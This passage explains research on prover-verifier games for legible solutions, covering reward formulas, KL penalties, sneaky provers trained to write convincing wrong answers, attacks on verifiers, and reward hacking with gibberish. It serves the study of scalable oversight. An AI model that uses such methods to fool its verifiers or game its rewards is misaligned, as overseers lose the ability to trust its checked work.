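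The prover writes by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This sampling makes it impossible to calculate directly how each parameter affects the score, so the prover has to learn from these numbers by reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the model changes in each update. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a typical set-up for language models, in which the reward is given at the last token and a separate value model estimates the expected reward from the unfinished text. Training then makes a token more likely to be chosen if the result was better than expected.

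The objective also includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(z \mid x, \text{role})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. In practice, the penalty for each token is $\beta$ times the difference between its log probabilities under the two models. If a solution has 100 tokens and the trained model gives each one 1.1 times the probability that the starting model did, the total penalty is about 0.48 when $\beta$ is 0.05, the usual value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and about 0.01 when $\beta$ is 0.001, the value Kim and Lee chose.

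Kirchner and colleagues say only that their penalty coefficient was small, but they used the same one for all their methods, including the correctness-only baseline. Differences in legibility between the methods therefore can't come from different settings of this penalty. This matters because the starting model had learned from human-written derivations, so a stronger penalty might have kept solutions readable on its own.

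### What carries over to the next round

At the start of each round, both models return to the weights they had before the first round. Only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier changes between rounds.

Earlier rounds therefore affect the prover only through the verifier. The round 2 prover does not retain a trick that worked in round 1. If it finds the trick again, it gets little reward for using it, because the new verifier has trained on examples of it.

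Restarting the provers each round makes rounds easier to compare, because if the sneaky prover needs more steps to fool a later verifier, training from earlier rounds can't have slowed it down. It also means that all of the final helpful prover's reinforcement learning took place in a single round, against the last verifier. Kirchner and colleagues could discard the earlier provers after sampling solutions from them.

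The whole procedure looks like this:

```
split the problems at random into equal halves: P_prover and P_verifier
saved["base"] = solutions to P_verifier from the base prover,
                using the prompt with two solved examples

for round i = 0, 1, 2, ...

    # Verifier phase
    data = a fixed number of solutions per problem in P_verifier,
           with equal shares from the sources in saved,
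           balancing correct and incorrect solutions in each source
    V = fresh copy of the initial small model
    for a fixed number of steps:
        pick problems from P_verifier and pairs of their solutions in data
        update V to reduce the pairwise loss + centring penalty

    # Prover phase
    prover = fresh copy of the initial large model
    until the stopping rule applies:
        pick problems x from P_prover
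        for each x:
            pick role = helpful or sneaky, with probability 1/2 each
            sample a batch of solutions z from prover(x, role)
            for each z:
                correct = SymPy grader(final answer of z, known answer to x)
                reward  = R(V(x, z), correct, role)
        update prover with PPO to increase reward - KL penalty

    # Material for later verifiers
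    saved[i] = solutions to P_verifier from prover, in both roles
```

The last step uses the verifier's half of the problems, which the prover hasn't trained on. Kirchner and colleagues don't specify which of the prover's checkpoints (copies saved during training) supplied the solutions in the main run. In a variant without roles, they sampled from every checkpoint in the round, which would also include tricks the prover had stopped using by the end.

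### Why the procedure needs known answers

The procedure uses the known answers to balance the verifier's data, to decide which solution in a pair should score higher, and to reward the prover for filling its role. Without these answers, the verifier would have no labels to learn from, and a sneaky prover could earn the same reward as a helpful one for the same solution.

Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where true answers are hard or expensive to collect. They hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write legible solutions in other domains. They trained on only one dataset and didn't test this, but they think training on more diverse domains could help. When only some answers have trusted labels, they suggest the verifier could also use unsupervised signals, such as whether several attempts at a problem agree.

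This limitation is serious because people most need help checking a strong model's work when they don't know the answer themselves, and those problems can't supply training data. A trained verifier can score a solution without being given the answer, so it could still help with those problems, but only if what it learned from problems with known answers carries over. Tests on new GSM8K problems show only that the training carries over to more problems of the same kind.

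### When a round ends and when training ends

According to OpenAI's announcement, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier. The paper has no such rule for the whole procedure, but it has several rules for ending the prover phase of a single round, which differ between experiments.

| Experiment | When the prover phase ends |
|---|---|
| Main run | The sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
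| Reward that always puts role-alignment first | The same, and fewer than 5% of the sneaky prover's solutions are correct |
| Reward for the verifier's score alone, with no roles | Average accuracy over the last 80 steps falls below 20% |
| Runs that supplied verifiers for the attack tests, and some comparisons of verifier sizes | After 4,000 steps |
| Correctness-only baseline, runs with the smallest and largest verifiers, and some other size comparisons | After 8,000 steps |

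In the main run, a round ends when the sneaky prover succeeds, whereas according to the announcement, training ends when it fails. The two are consistent if each success leads to another round and the first failure ends training. But under the main run's rule, a round in which the sneaky prover never succeeds would never end, so an implementation also needs a limit on the number of steps.

Kim and Lee set such a limit. They ended a round when the sneaky prover's average score overtook the helpful prover's, or after eight passes through the data. When they reproduced the original game, the sneaky prover failed to catch up within eight passes in round 4, and they ended training. In practice, therefore, "can no longer convince" means that the prover didn't succeed within a set amount of training, and a longer search might have succeeded.

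The early-stopping rule also affects which version of the helpful prover the round produces. The two roles share one set of weights, so they stop training together, and the sneaky prover's progress determines when, even if the helpful prover was better earlier. Kirchner and colleagues report no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds of fixed length.

### Tuned and default settings

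Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune their settings thoroughly. They mainly adjusted how much of the verifier's data came from each earlier round. For the optimizer, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the KL coefficient, among other things, they used the defaults from ChatGPT's post-training, which they don't list. Anyone outside OpenAI who wants to run the procedure has to choose these values again. Kim and Lee published theirs, for their version with a separate solver and translator:

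| Setting | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | GPT-4 family, size undisclosed | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Small model | GPT-4 family, size undisclosed | Qwen2-1.5B |
| Verifier loss | Pairwise | Cross-entropy |
| Centring coefficient $\lambda$ | Not reported | 0.005 |
| Weight of each round in the verifier's data | Equal | Doubles each round |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | PPO | RLOO |
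| KL coefficient $\beta$ | ChatGPT default, not reported | 0.001 |
| Solutions per prompt | Not reported | 4 |
| Correct answer in the sneaky prompt | No | Yes |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others in its batch, so it doesn't need a value model.

Kirchner and colleagues tuned only one setting, the data mixture. They tuned it with a relative verifier size of one thousandth and the reward that worked best, and chose the mixture according to whether the verifier became more robust from round to round. A rise in robustness in that configuration is therefore partly a result of the selection. It shows that some mixture produces the rise, but not that a typical mixture would.

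The researchers reused the same mixture for other verifier sizes and for the reward that puts role-alignment first. For the reward based only on the verifier's score, they tuned the mixture separately, again at the one-thousandth verifier size. They acknowledge that reusing the mixture may have understated how well the other set-ups can perform, so a failure in one of them is weak evidence against that set-up. An improvement at another verifier size is better evidence for the method than the same improvement at the size they tuned.

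## Three ways to reward the prover, and why one worked best

Kirchner and colleagues tried three formulas for calculating each solution's reward in the prover phase. Two combine the verifier's score with the prover's role and whether the final answer is correct, and the third uses only the verifier's score. In the formula that worked best, they intentionally violated a condition of their theorem.

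### The formulas

As before, the verifier gives solution $z$ to problem $x$ a raw score $V(x,z)$, which can be any real number, and $q$ is 1 if the solution is role-aligned and 0 if it is misaligned.

Signed relative convincingness (SRC) compares each solution with the others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. With $n$ solutions in the batch, the centred score of solution $z_i$ is

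$$d_i = V(x,z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V(x,z_j),$$

and the reward is

$$R_{\text{SRC}}(z_i) = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } d_i \le 0,\\ (2q-1)\,d_i & \text{if } d_i > 0.\end{cases}$$

The factor $2q-1$ is 1 for an aligned solution and −1 for a misaligned one. A solution that scores above the batch average therefore receives its centred score if it is aligned and the negative of that score if it is misaligned. Every solution at or below the average receives −1, whether it is right or wrong.

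Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) looks at role-alignment first:

$$R_{\text{CGC}}(z) = \begin{cases}V(x,z) & \text{if } q = 1,\\ -2 & \text{if } q = 0.\end{cases}$$

The constant has to be lower than every score the verifier gives, and in practice −2 was. If we add 2 to every reward, CGC gives 0 for a misaligned solution and $V+2$ for an aligned one. This has the same form as the simple reward of 0 or $1+v$, which satisfies both of the theorem's conditions.

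The remaining formula has no roles at all:

$$R_{\text{goodhart}}(z) = V(x,z).$$

Kirchner and colleagues call training with this reward iterative goodharting. A convincing wrong solution earns exactly as much as an equally convincing right one.

### One batch under each formula

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem. The first and third are correct, and the second and fourth are incorrect. The verifier gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5, in that order. SRC subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score.

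| Helpful prover's solution | Score | Centred score | SRC | CGC | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Incorrect | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

All three formulas rank the convincing correct solution highest, but they differ in how they rank the middle two. CGC ranks the unconvincing correct solution (−0.5) above the convincing incorrect one (−2), while SRC ranks the convincing incorrect one higher (−0.75 versus −1). The theorem requires every aligned solution to earn more than every misaligned one, so SRC fails that requirement here.

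SRC still doesn't teach the helpful prover to write convincing errors. PPO makes a solution more likely when its reward is better than expected. The batch average, a rough stand-in for the expected reward, is −0.25 under SRC. Both middle solutions get less than that, so training makes both rarer and reduces the unconvincing correct one slightly more. Under CGC the average is −0.625. The unconvincing correct solution gets slightly more than that, so training makes it more common despite its low verifier score.

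If the same four solutions came from the sneaky prover, the incorrect ones would be role-aligned. The reward based only on the score wouldn't change, since it ignores roles.

| Sneaky prover's solution | Score | Centred score | SRC | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.75 | −1.75 | −2 |
| Incorrect | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −2 |
| Incorrect | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −1.5 |

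This time SRC ranks no misaligned solution above an aligned one, although it ties the last two. The convincing correct solution gets −1.75, the lowest reward in the batch. The reversal in the helpful prover's batch happens only when a misaligned solution scores above the average by less than 1, because it then loses less than the flat penalty.

How often this happens depends on how much the verifier's scores vary within a batch. If they differ by only a few tenths, nearly every solution with an above-average score gets a higher reward than every solution with a below-average score, whether or not it is aligned. If they differ by five or ten points, the most convincing misaligned solutions usually get the lowest rewards.

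SRC and CGC also respond differently to the overall level of the scores, which only the verifier's small centring penalty keeps near zero. Suppose all four scores were 10 points higher. The SRC rewards would stay the same. Under CGC, the helpful prover's correct solutions would earn 12 and 9.5 and its incorrect ones would still earn −2, so being right would matter far more than being convincing. If the scores were instead 5 points lower than they are, the correct solutions would earn −3 and −5.5, and the prover would do better by getting the problem wrong and earning −2. This is why the constant must be below all of the scores.

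### Why put convincingness first

Kirchner and colleagues gave every below-average solution −1 to put convincingness ahead of role-alignment, and they say this helps training converge. They don't explain why, but the sneaky prover's behavior at the start of a round suggests a reason. The underlying model is fairly good at these problems, so it may keep solving them correctly even when prompted to include a flaw. It might write three correct solutions that each score 2 and one clumsy wrong solution that scores −1, for an average of 1.25.

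Under CGC the correct solutions get −2 each and the clumsy error gets −1, so training makes clumsy errors more common. Under SRC the correct solutions get −0.75 each and the clumsy error gets −1, so training makes it rarer. If the clumsy error is replaced with a subtle one that scores 2.5, SRC gives the error 0.375 and each correct solution −1. SRC therefore pushes the sneaky prover towards wrong answers only once it can write ones that look better than its average attempt, while CGC pushes it towards wrong answers of any quality, which it can learn to make convincing later.

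The training curves are consistent with this explanation. Under CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, and its convincingness rose more slowly than under SRC. Under SRC, both roles became steadily more convincing throughout each round, while accuracy changed less regularly.

Kirchner and colleagues report no separate test of the flat penalty. SRC and CGC also differ in whether they centre the scores, and in whether a misaligned solution loses its own score or a constant. The comparison changed all of these features at once, so it is stronger evidence for SRC as a whole than for any one part.

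A variant from Kim and Lee helps a little here. For their translator, they divide the centred scores by the batch's standard deviation, so that every batch has the same spread, and then give −2 to every misaligned solution and every aligned solution at or below the average. On the helpful prover's batch above, this gives about 1.3 to the convincing correct solution and −2 to each of the others. A convincing wrong solution now at best ties with an unconvincing correct one. With four solutions per prompt, normalized scores stay within about ±1.73, so −2 is always the lowest reward.

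Kim and Lee's translator can also be aligned and wrong, because in the faithful role it has to keep the solver's answer, and the solver makes mistakes. In that case an above-average score counts against the translator, as it does for misaligned solutions under SRC. They report stable training with this reward. Their models and set-up were different, but the result suggests that ranking convincing errors above unconvincing correct solutions may not be essential, and that the useful part may be withholding reward from anything that scores below average.

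### What happened under CGC

Kirchner and colleagues trained with CGC at a relative verifier size of one thousandth, the same size at which SRC had worked. As the verifier becomes more robust, the sneaky prover should need more reinforcement learning steps in each round before its wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. With CGC, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and only began to rise from round 5. So for part of the run, each new verifier was easier to fool than the last, even though it had trained on the solutions that fooled earlier verifiers.

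Given the late rise, CGC may work slowly. Kirchner and colleagues say that the verifier may have needed more rounds, and that they may not have found the best settings for this reward. The second point is substantial because they trained CGC with a data mixture they had tuned for SRC.

They also describe SRC as the most effective of their rewards for improving legibility, but because CGC's training dynamics were worse, they never asked people to judge solutions from CGC training. We therefore don't know whether people would have found CGC's helpful solutions harder to check.

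### Did the verifier learn style instead of correctness?

Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that the problem arose because, in later rounds, which role wrote a solution is a good clue to whether it is correct. If the two roles develop different styles, the verifier can predict correctness from style and never learn to check the mathematics.

Suppose the helpful prover wrote 95% of the correct solutions and the sneaky prover wrote 95% of the incorrect ones, and each always opens with its own stock phrase. A verifier that reads only the opening will label 95% of solutions correctly. Once it scores the correct solution far above the incorrect one in most pairs, those pairs have almost no further effect on its training, so further training does little to teach it arithmetic. In the next round, a new sneaky prover only has to find the helpful prover's opening and put it in front of a wrong solution.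 That would explain why the sneaky prover could succeed faster in a later round than in an earlier one.

CGC seems likely to encourage this drift because it immediately rewards the sneaky prover for any wrong solution. The two roles can therefore diverge before the sneaky prover has learned to write anything that resembles a good solution.

Kirchner and colleagues tested how different the two roles were by training a discriminator to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a given solution. The discriminator was a very small model, so that it could detect little more than surface features. They trained a separate one for each of a series of checkpoints 400 steps apart, using a small dataset with equal numbers of solutions from each role.

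They measured the discriminator's success by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's machine learning page *Classification* explains it as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, with helpful solutions as the positive examples, a discriminator might score three helpful solutions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sneaky ones 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six helpful-sneaky pairs correctly, missing only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC is 1 for a perfect discriminator and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

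| Reward | Early rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | Roles separate after a short time, and AUC is close to 1 by the end of the first round | AUC stays close to 0.5 throughout |
| CGC | Roles highly separable | Roles still highly separable |

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it is a correlation across two training schemes. A high AUC shows that stylistic cues were available to the verifier, but it doesn't show that the verifier relied on them. A more direct test would be to rewrite correct solutions in the sneaky prover's style and see whether their scores fall.

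The causal direction is also uncertain. A sneaky prover can fool a weak verifier without imitating the helpful prover, so the roles might have stayed distinct under CGC because the verifier was easy to fool. CGC rounds also had an extra stopping condition, that fewer than 5% of the sneaky prover's solutions be correct, and the additional training needed to meet it may have made the roles more distinct.

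SRC's early rounds also fit the hypothesis poorly. The roles separated quickly in those rounds too, yet later verifiers became more robust, so early separation can't be enough on its own to stall training. Perhaps it does damage only when it persists, or perhaps SRC rounds produced enough useful wrong solutions before the roles had separated completely.

The AUC of 0.5 in SRC's last round could mean that the sneaky prover had learned to write wrong solutions that look just like helpful ones. But in later SRC rounds the sneaky prover also took longer to bring its accuracy below 10%. While it was still writing mostly correct solutions, that alone would have made the two roles hard to tell apart.

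Kirchner and colleagues' practical advice holds despite these doubts. They recommend that designers of prover–verifier games check whether the rewards encourage the roles to separate early. The check takes little compute because it needs only a tiny model and some saved solutions.

### Rewarding the score alone

Iterative goodharting avoids the problem of role-specific styles by having no roles. Kirchner and colleagues treat it as a baseline because it is the closest of the three methods to ordinary training against a reward model. The prover's incentive resembles the one in Anil and colleagues' 2021 game, where the prover was rewarded for every "yes" from the verifier, whether or not it was correct.

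Without a bonus for role-alignment, the theorem no longer holds. A counterexample is a verifier that gives every solution 0, paired with a prover that is always wrong. The verifier's loss is zero because it rejects only wrong solutions, and the prover can't do better because every solution scores 0. This pair can be an equilibrium if the prover breaks the tie by being wrong, but it isn't complete. In practice, the verifier is trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so rejecting everything would not minimize its loss.

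A prover trained only on the verifier's score should become more accurate at first, as it learns to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. Its accuracy should later fall, as it learns which incorrect solutions also score highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traced this pattern in detail, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges so that the researchers could compare the score being maximized with the one that mattered. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the finding that the gold score first rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the model and its starting point, then declines. In iterative goodharting, the verifier supplies the score being maximized, and the final-answer grader takes the place of the gold-standard model.

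A stronger KL penalty might not have prevented the decline. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

Kirchner and colleagues let the decline happen, ending each round when the prover's training accuracy fell below 0.2, and then trained the next verifier on the results. This made the verifiers harder to fool. Across relative verifier sizes from 0.0001 to 1, over-optimization generally came later in later rounds, with some backsliding at 0.001.

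| Relative verifier size | Result of iterative goodharting |
|---|---|
| One thousandth or smaller | Smaller benefit, with some backsliding at one thousandth |
| About three thousandths to one hundredth | Largest benefit |
| 1 (as large as the prover) | Smaller benefit |

Up to one hundredth, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to reach what the paper calls perfect robustness, meaning that the prover's accuracy never fell below the threshold during 8,000 training steps. This standard is lenient, since a prover whose accuracy fell to 30% would still pass. Larger verifiers also let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy.

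The researchers tuned the data mixture for iterative goodharting at one thousandth, one of the sizes that benefited less. The larger gains at three thousandths and one hundredth are more credible because they didn't come from tuning at those sizes. SRC also had a mixture tuned for it at one thousandth, and its verifiers improved more consistently there than those from iterative goodharting. The step counts aren't comparable, because the two kinds of round had different stopping rules.

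Kirchner and colleagues conclude that iterative goodharting makes verifiers somewhat sounder, and they later used all three rewards to attack finished verifiers. They didn't find enough evidence that iterative goodharting makes solutions more legible to people. A small pilot study, with design flaws that they acknowledge, found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions from one round to the next.

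## How the verifier's resistance to deception changed

Kirchner and colleagues counted how many reinforcement learning steps the sneaky prover needed in each round before its incorrect solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. In the main run, which used the SRC reward, this count rose with each new round. Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds, so the rise suggests that the new data made the verifier harder to fool.

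### What a step count measures

The step count is best read as a measure of the compute needed to fool the verifier. Soundness is a much stronger property, because a sound verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover in the class could write, however long the prover searches. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that limit only an average error. A step count provides neither guarantee, since it describes how one prover performed when trained in one way.

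This measure also uses average scores, which can hide a lot of successful deception. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions average 2, while half of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score 3 and the other half score −3. The wrong solutions average 0, so the attack hasn't succeeded yet by this measure, although half of them score higher than the average correct solution.

The sneaky prover's target can also change, because it has to match the helpful prover from the same round. If later helpful provers write solutions that score higher, the sneaky prover needs a higher score too. The count could then rise even if the verifier still scored wrong solutions as highly as before. That would still help someone who uses the verifier to choose between solutions, but it wouldn't mean the verifier had become better at spotting errors.

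### Attackers trained only to deceive

The count may also be rising because the two provers share one set of weights in the main run, so every update that makes the helpful prover more accurate also changes the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this sharing is why the helpful prover's accuracy drops at the end of each round, when the sneaky prover is turning to wrong answers. Training the helpful prover could also interfere with the sneaky one. For example, if a later verifier gave the helpful prover a clearer signal, training might pull the shared weights more strongly towards correct answers and slow the sneaky prover down.

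To rule this out, the researchers trained new provers only in the sneaky role and used them to attack finished verifiers. Anil and colleagues had stress-tested their verifiers in 2021 for a related reason. They warned that a verifier can be accurate during training because it has learned to spot a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that gives the answer away. A prover that keeps training against a frozen verifier can drop the tell, and the verifier then has to rely on whatever checking it has learned.

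Kirchner and colleagues ran three attacks, one for each of their reward formulas.

| Attack | Why they ran it | When it counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | Same reward as in training, but without shared weights | 95% of the attacker's solutions are wrong, and its wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones from that round |
| CGC | Tests whether robustness carries over to another reward for deception | Same as for SRC |
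| Goodharting | Tests whether robustness carries over to a prover that only maximizes its score | The prover's accuracy falls below 20% |

The three attacks targeted verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training, numbered 0 to 4. All three generally needed more steps against later verifiers. Because this pattern held for the SRC attack too, shared weights can't fully explain the rise in the main run.

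At a relative verifier size of one hundredth, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against any verifier after round 0. The provers used to train these verifiers had only 4,000 steps per round, half as many as the attackers. Two of the three attacks also used rewards that weren't used in the verifiers' training. This is the best evidence in the paper that the verifiers learned something more general than how to spot the specific tricks they had already seen, and the researchers hadn't tuned the data mixture at this verifier size. But because no attack after round 0 succeeded within the step limit, we can't tell from this result whether the round 4 verifier was any better than the round 1 verifier.

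Verifiers at the one-thousandth size were weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that the SRC and goodharting attacks could still exploit them until round 4, the last round, so these verifiers resisted the attacks only at the very end, if at all. The main run also used a verifier of this size, so for most of that training the helpful prover was probably learning to satisfy a verifier that a dedicated attacker could have fooled.

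Robustness didn't always carry over from one reward to another. The researchers also used SRC and CGC attackers against verifiers from iterative goodharting, at relative sizes of one thousandth and three thousandths. Later verifiers were only sometimes harder to fool. Training against a prover that is rewarded only for a high score seems to prepare a verifier less well for deliberate deception than training against deliberate deception prepares it for that kind of prover, though the comparison covers only two sizes and two attacks.

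### Attacks nobody tried

All three attacks use reinforcement learning on the verifier's score to search for exploits, and the attackers come from the same model family as the helpful prover. This fits the definition of soundness, which covers only that family, but it makes the results weak evidence of how well the verifier would resist a stronger model or one trained differently.

Kirchner and colleagues say that a fuller evaluation would include common white-box and black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the verifier's parameters and use them to calculate which changes to a text would raise the verifier's score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Anil and colleagues came close to a white-box attack when they optimized messages directly against the frozen verifier, but they noted that incorrect proofs that would convince it might still exist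 and be hard to find. White-box attacks are harder on text because an attacker can't adjust tokens by small amounts, but researchers have found such attacks on language models.

Later work on other verifiers shows that a reinforcement learning attack can miss simple weaknesses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied models that decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a known reference answer. The researchers used one of these, the small general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model, which never learned to exploit it. But when they tried simple tricks of their own, the verifier accepted an empty symbol, such as a single opening brace, 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. They suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model wasn't strong enough to find these weaknesses.

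Finetuning that same small model to be a better verifier raised its recall on a fixed test set of ordinary solutions from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But it became less resistant to strange solutions, and it did worse than the original in reinforcement learning because, after about 450 iterations, the model in training learned to earn reward with single symbols and long stretches of nonsense.

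There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to the OpenAI verifiers. The finetuned verifier had learned from labelled examples, not from repeated rounds of attack. It was also generative, meaning it wrote out reasoning before its verdict, and an attacker can steer that reasoning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly, were far more robust. Each of six representative kinds of trick fooled two versions of one such verifier, xVerify, at most 1.1% of the time, and the larger version also remained robust during reinforcement learning. The verifiers in checkability training output a score without any written reasoning, so they are closer to the discriminative kind. Still, testing the OpenAI verifiers on a few fixed probes would have taken little effort and could have revealed failures that 8,000 steps of training didn't.

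Running standard attacks wouldn't settle the matter either, since a verifier could withstand an attack that was merely a bad fit for it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that existing attacks on text models usually failed against reward models, partly because the attacks were designed for older, weaker models.

Kirchner and colleagues mention no repeated runs with different random seeds. Reinforcement learning is noisy, and the number of steps before a prover finds an exploit could vary a good deal between runs, so small differences between neighbouring rounds are weak evidence. The researchers rely instead on agreement between the attacks, which tend to rank the verifiers in a similar order from easiest to hardest to fool. This agreement makes it less likely that the overall rise in resistance is an accident of one attack. It doesn't rule out luck in training the verifiers,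 because all three attacks target the same ones.

Some support comes from outside OpenAI. Kim and Lee found that the sneaky player in their translator version of the game needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1, though they report no separate attackers. Training a scoring model on examples that fool it has also worked for general reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* found that this method made reward models more robust to reward hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that models trained against such reward models tended to drift less from their starting point, and concludes that the reward models were harder to exploit. Neither reward-model paper tested checkability training, but their findings make its central result less surprising.

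### Picking the best of many solutions

The researchers also tested the verifier without an attacker, using best-of-$n$ selection. The prover writes $n$ solutions to a problem, the verifier picks the one it scores highest, and the measure is how often that solution is correct.

Comparing rounds this way can be misleading because the helpful prover also improves. If it is right 50% of the time in an early round and 80% in a later one, a verifier that picks at random will improve from 50% to 80% without having learned anything. Kirchner and colleagues therefore combined, for each problem, $n/2$ correct and $n/2$ incorrect solutions from the current round's helpful prover, so that picking at random always gives 50%.

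In the library problem with $n=4$, if the verifier scores two correct solutions 1.2 and 0.9, and two incorrect ones 1.5 and −0.8, it picks the incorrect solution that scored 1.5 and fails. If a later verifier lowers that score to 0.5 and keeps the other scores the same, it picks the correct solution that scored 1.2 and succeeds.

The verifier succeeds if the solution it scores highest is correct. Rare mistakes are therefore more likely to make it fail as $n$ grows. For example, a verifier might score every correct solution above all incorrect ones except a random 1%, which it scores highest of all. It then succeeds only if none of that 1% appear among the $n/2$ incorrect solutions, which happens with probability $0.99^{n/2}$.

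| $n$ | Incorrect solutions in the pool | Chance that the verifier picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 100 | 37% |

This verifier looks almost perfect with two solutions but does worse than chance with 200. Using a large $n$ is therefore a mild kind of attack, because it picks out ordinary mistakes that happen to look convincing. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same effect in 2021 when they let a verifier choose from very many candidates.

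Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem from each round's helpful prover to get enough correct and incorrect ones. Balanced best-of-$n$ accuracy rose over the rounds. They concluded that the verifier had become better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even after controlling for how often the prover was right.

However, the researchers tested each verifier on solutions from its own round, so both the verifier and the solutions changed, and the rise could come from either. Later verifiers may have been better at catching mistakes, or later helpful provers may have made mistakes that were easier to catch. Testing every verifier on the same solutions would separate these explanations. The distinction matters less for checkability, which is a property of a prover and a verifier together, than for a claim that the verifier itself improved.

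The set of problems may have changed too. A problem qualifies only if the prover produced at least $n/2$ correct and $n/2$ incorrect solutions to it, which excludes problems that it almost always or almost never solves. As the prover improves, some problems drop out because it no longer makes enough mistakes on them, and others that were once too hard begin to qualify.

The incorrect solutions here also come from a prover that was trying to produce correct ones, so the measure shows little about resistance to deliberate deception. For example, at three thousandths, the verifiers from iterative goodharting also improved in balanced best-of-$n$ accuracy over the rounds, although their resistance to SRC and CGC attackers didn't reliably improve.

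### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Kirchner and colleagues repeated checkability training with verifiers of different sizes, keeping the prover's size fixed. Training looked much the same when the verifier was between one thousandth and $10^{-1.8}$ (about one sixty-third) of the prover's size. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover drifted towards wrong answers within each round. Larger verifiers in this range were harder to exploit. The method failed when the verifier was smaller or larger than this.

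| Relative verifier size | What happened with the SRC reward |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, inaccurate provers and degenerate text |
| One thousandth | Stable training, but two attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| One hundredth | Stable training, and no attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| One sixty-third | Training much like that at one thousandth |
| 1 (as large as the prover) | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and no gain in robustness over the rounds |

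A sample from round 0 with the smallest verifier is an example of this degenerate text. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age, which is 45. The solution opens with a long run of near-identical sentences about defining "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions". It then calculates 3 × 5 as 190, switches to dollars, and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

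Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier with too little capability may be unable to verify solutions. Its scores would then reflect something other than correctness, and a prover rewarded for high scores would learn to produce it. In this case, the scores seem to have reflected how careful a solution's introduction sounded.

*Trust but Verify* also links success to what the verifier knows. Its strong results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, came in chemistry and physics, where the frozen verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover over many rounds. In a preliminary experiment that they judged informally, Kim and Lee saw only limited improvement in legibility with a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

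Kirchner and colleagues propose a different explanation for verifiers as large as the prover. If the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes and find errors that the verifier will miss. Retraining the verifier may not help much if the prover can anticipate the new mistakes as well. Someone could test this with a verifier of the same size from an unrelated model family, which should miss different errors. If the explanation is right, that verifier should become more robust over the rounds.

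Similarity would explain why the largest verifier didn't become more robust, but it doesn't obviously explain why the solutions were hard to read. A simpler explanation for their poor readability may be that a verifier as capable as the prover can often follow a badly written solution or work out the answer itself, so the prover gains little by writing clearly. The theorem's perfect classifier is the extreme case.

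These experiments varied the size of the verifier but not the prover, so it is hard to say whether the verifier's relative or absolute size matters. The verifier at one ten-thousandth of the prover's size may have been too small to follow grade-school arithmetic from any prover. If so, the lower limit depends on the problems, and a much larger prover could work with a verifier less than one ten-thousandth of its size, as long as that verifier could follow the steps. Testing this would require provers of several sizes. Kirchner and colleagues also report no results for the SRC reward with verifiers between one sixty-third of the prover's size and its full size, so the method could stop working anywhere in that range.

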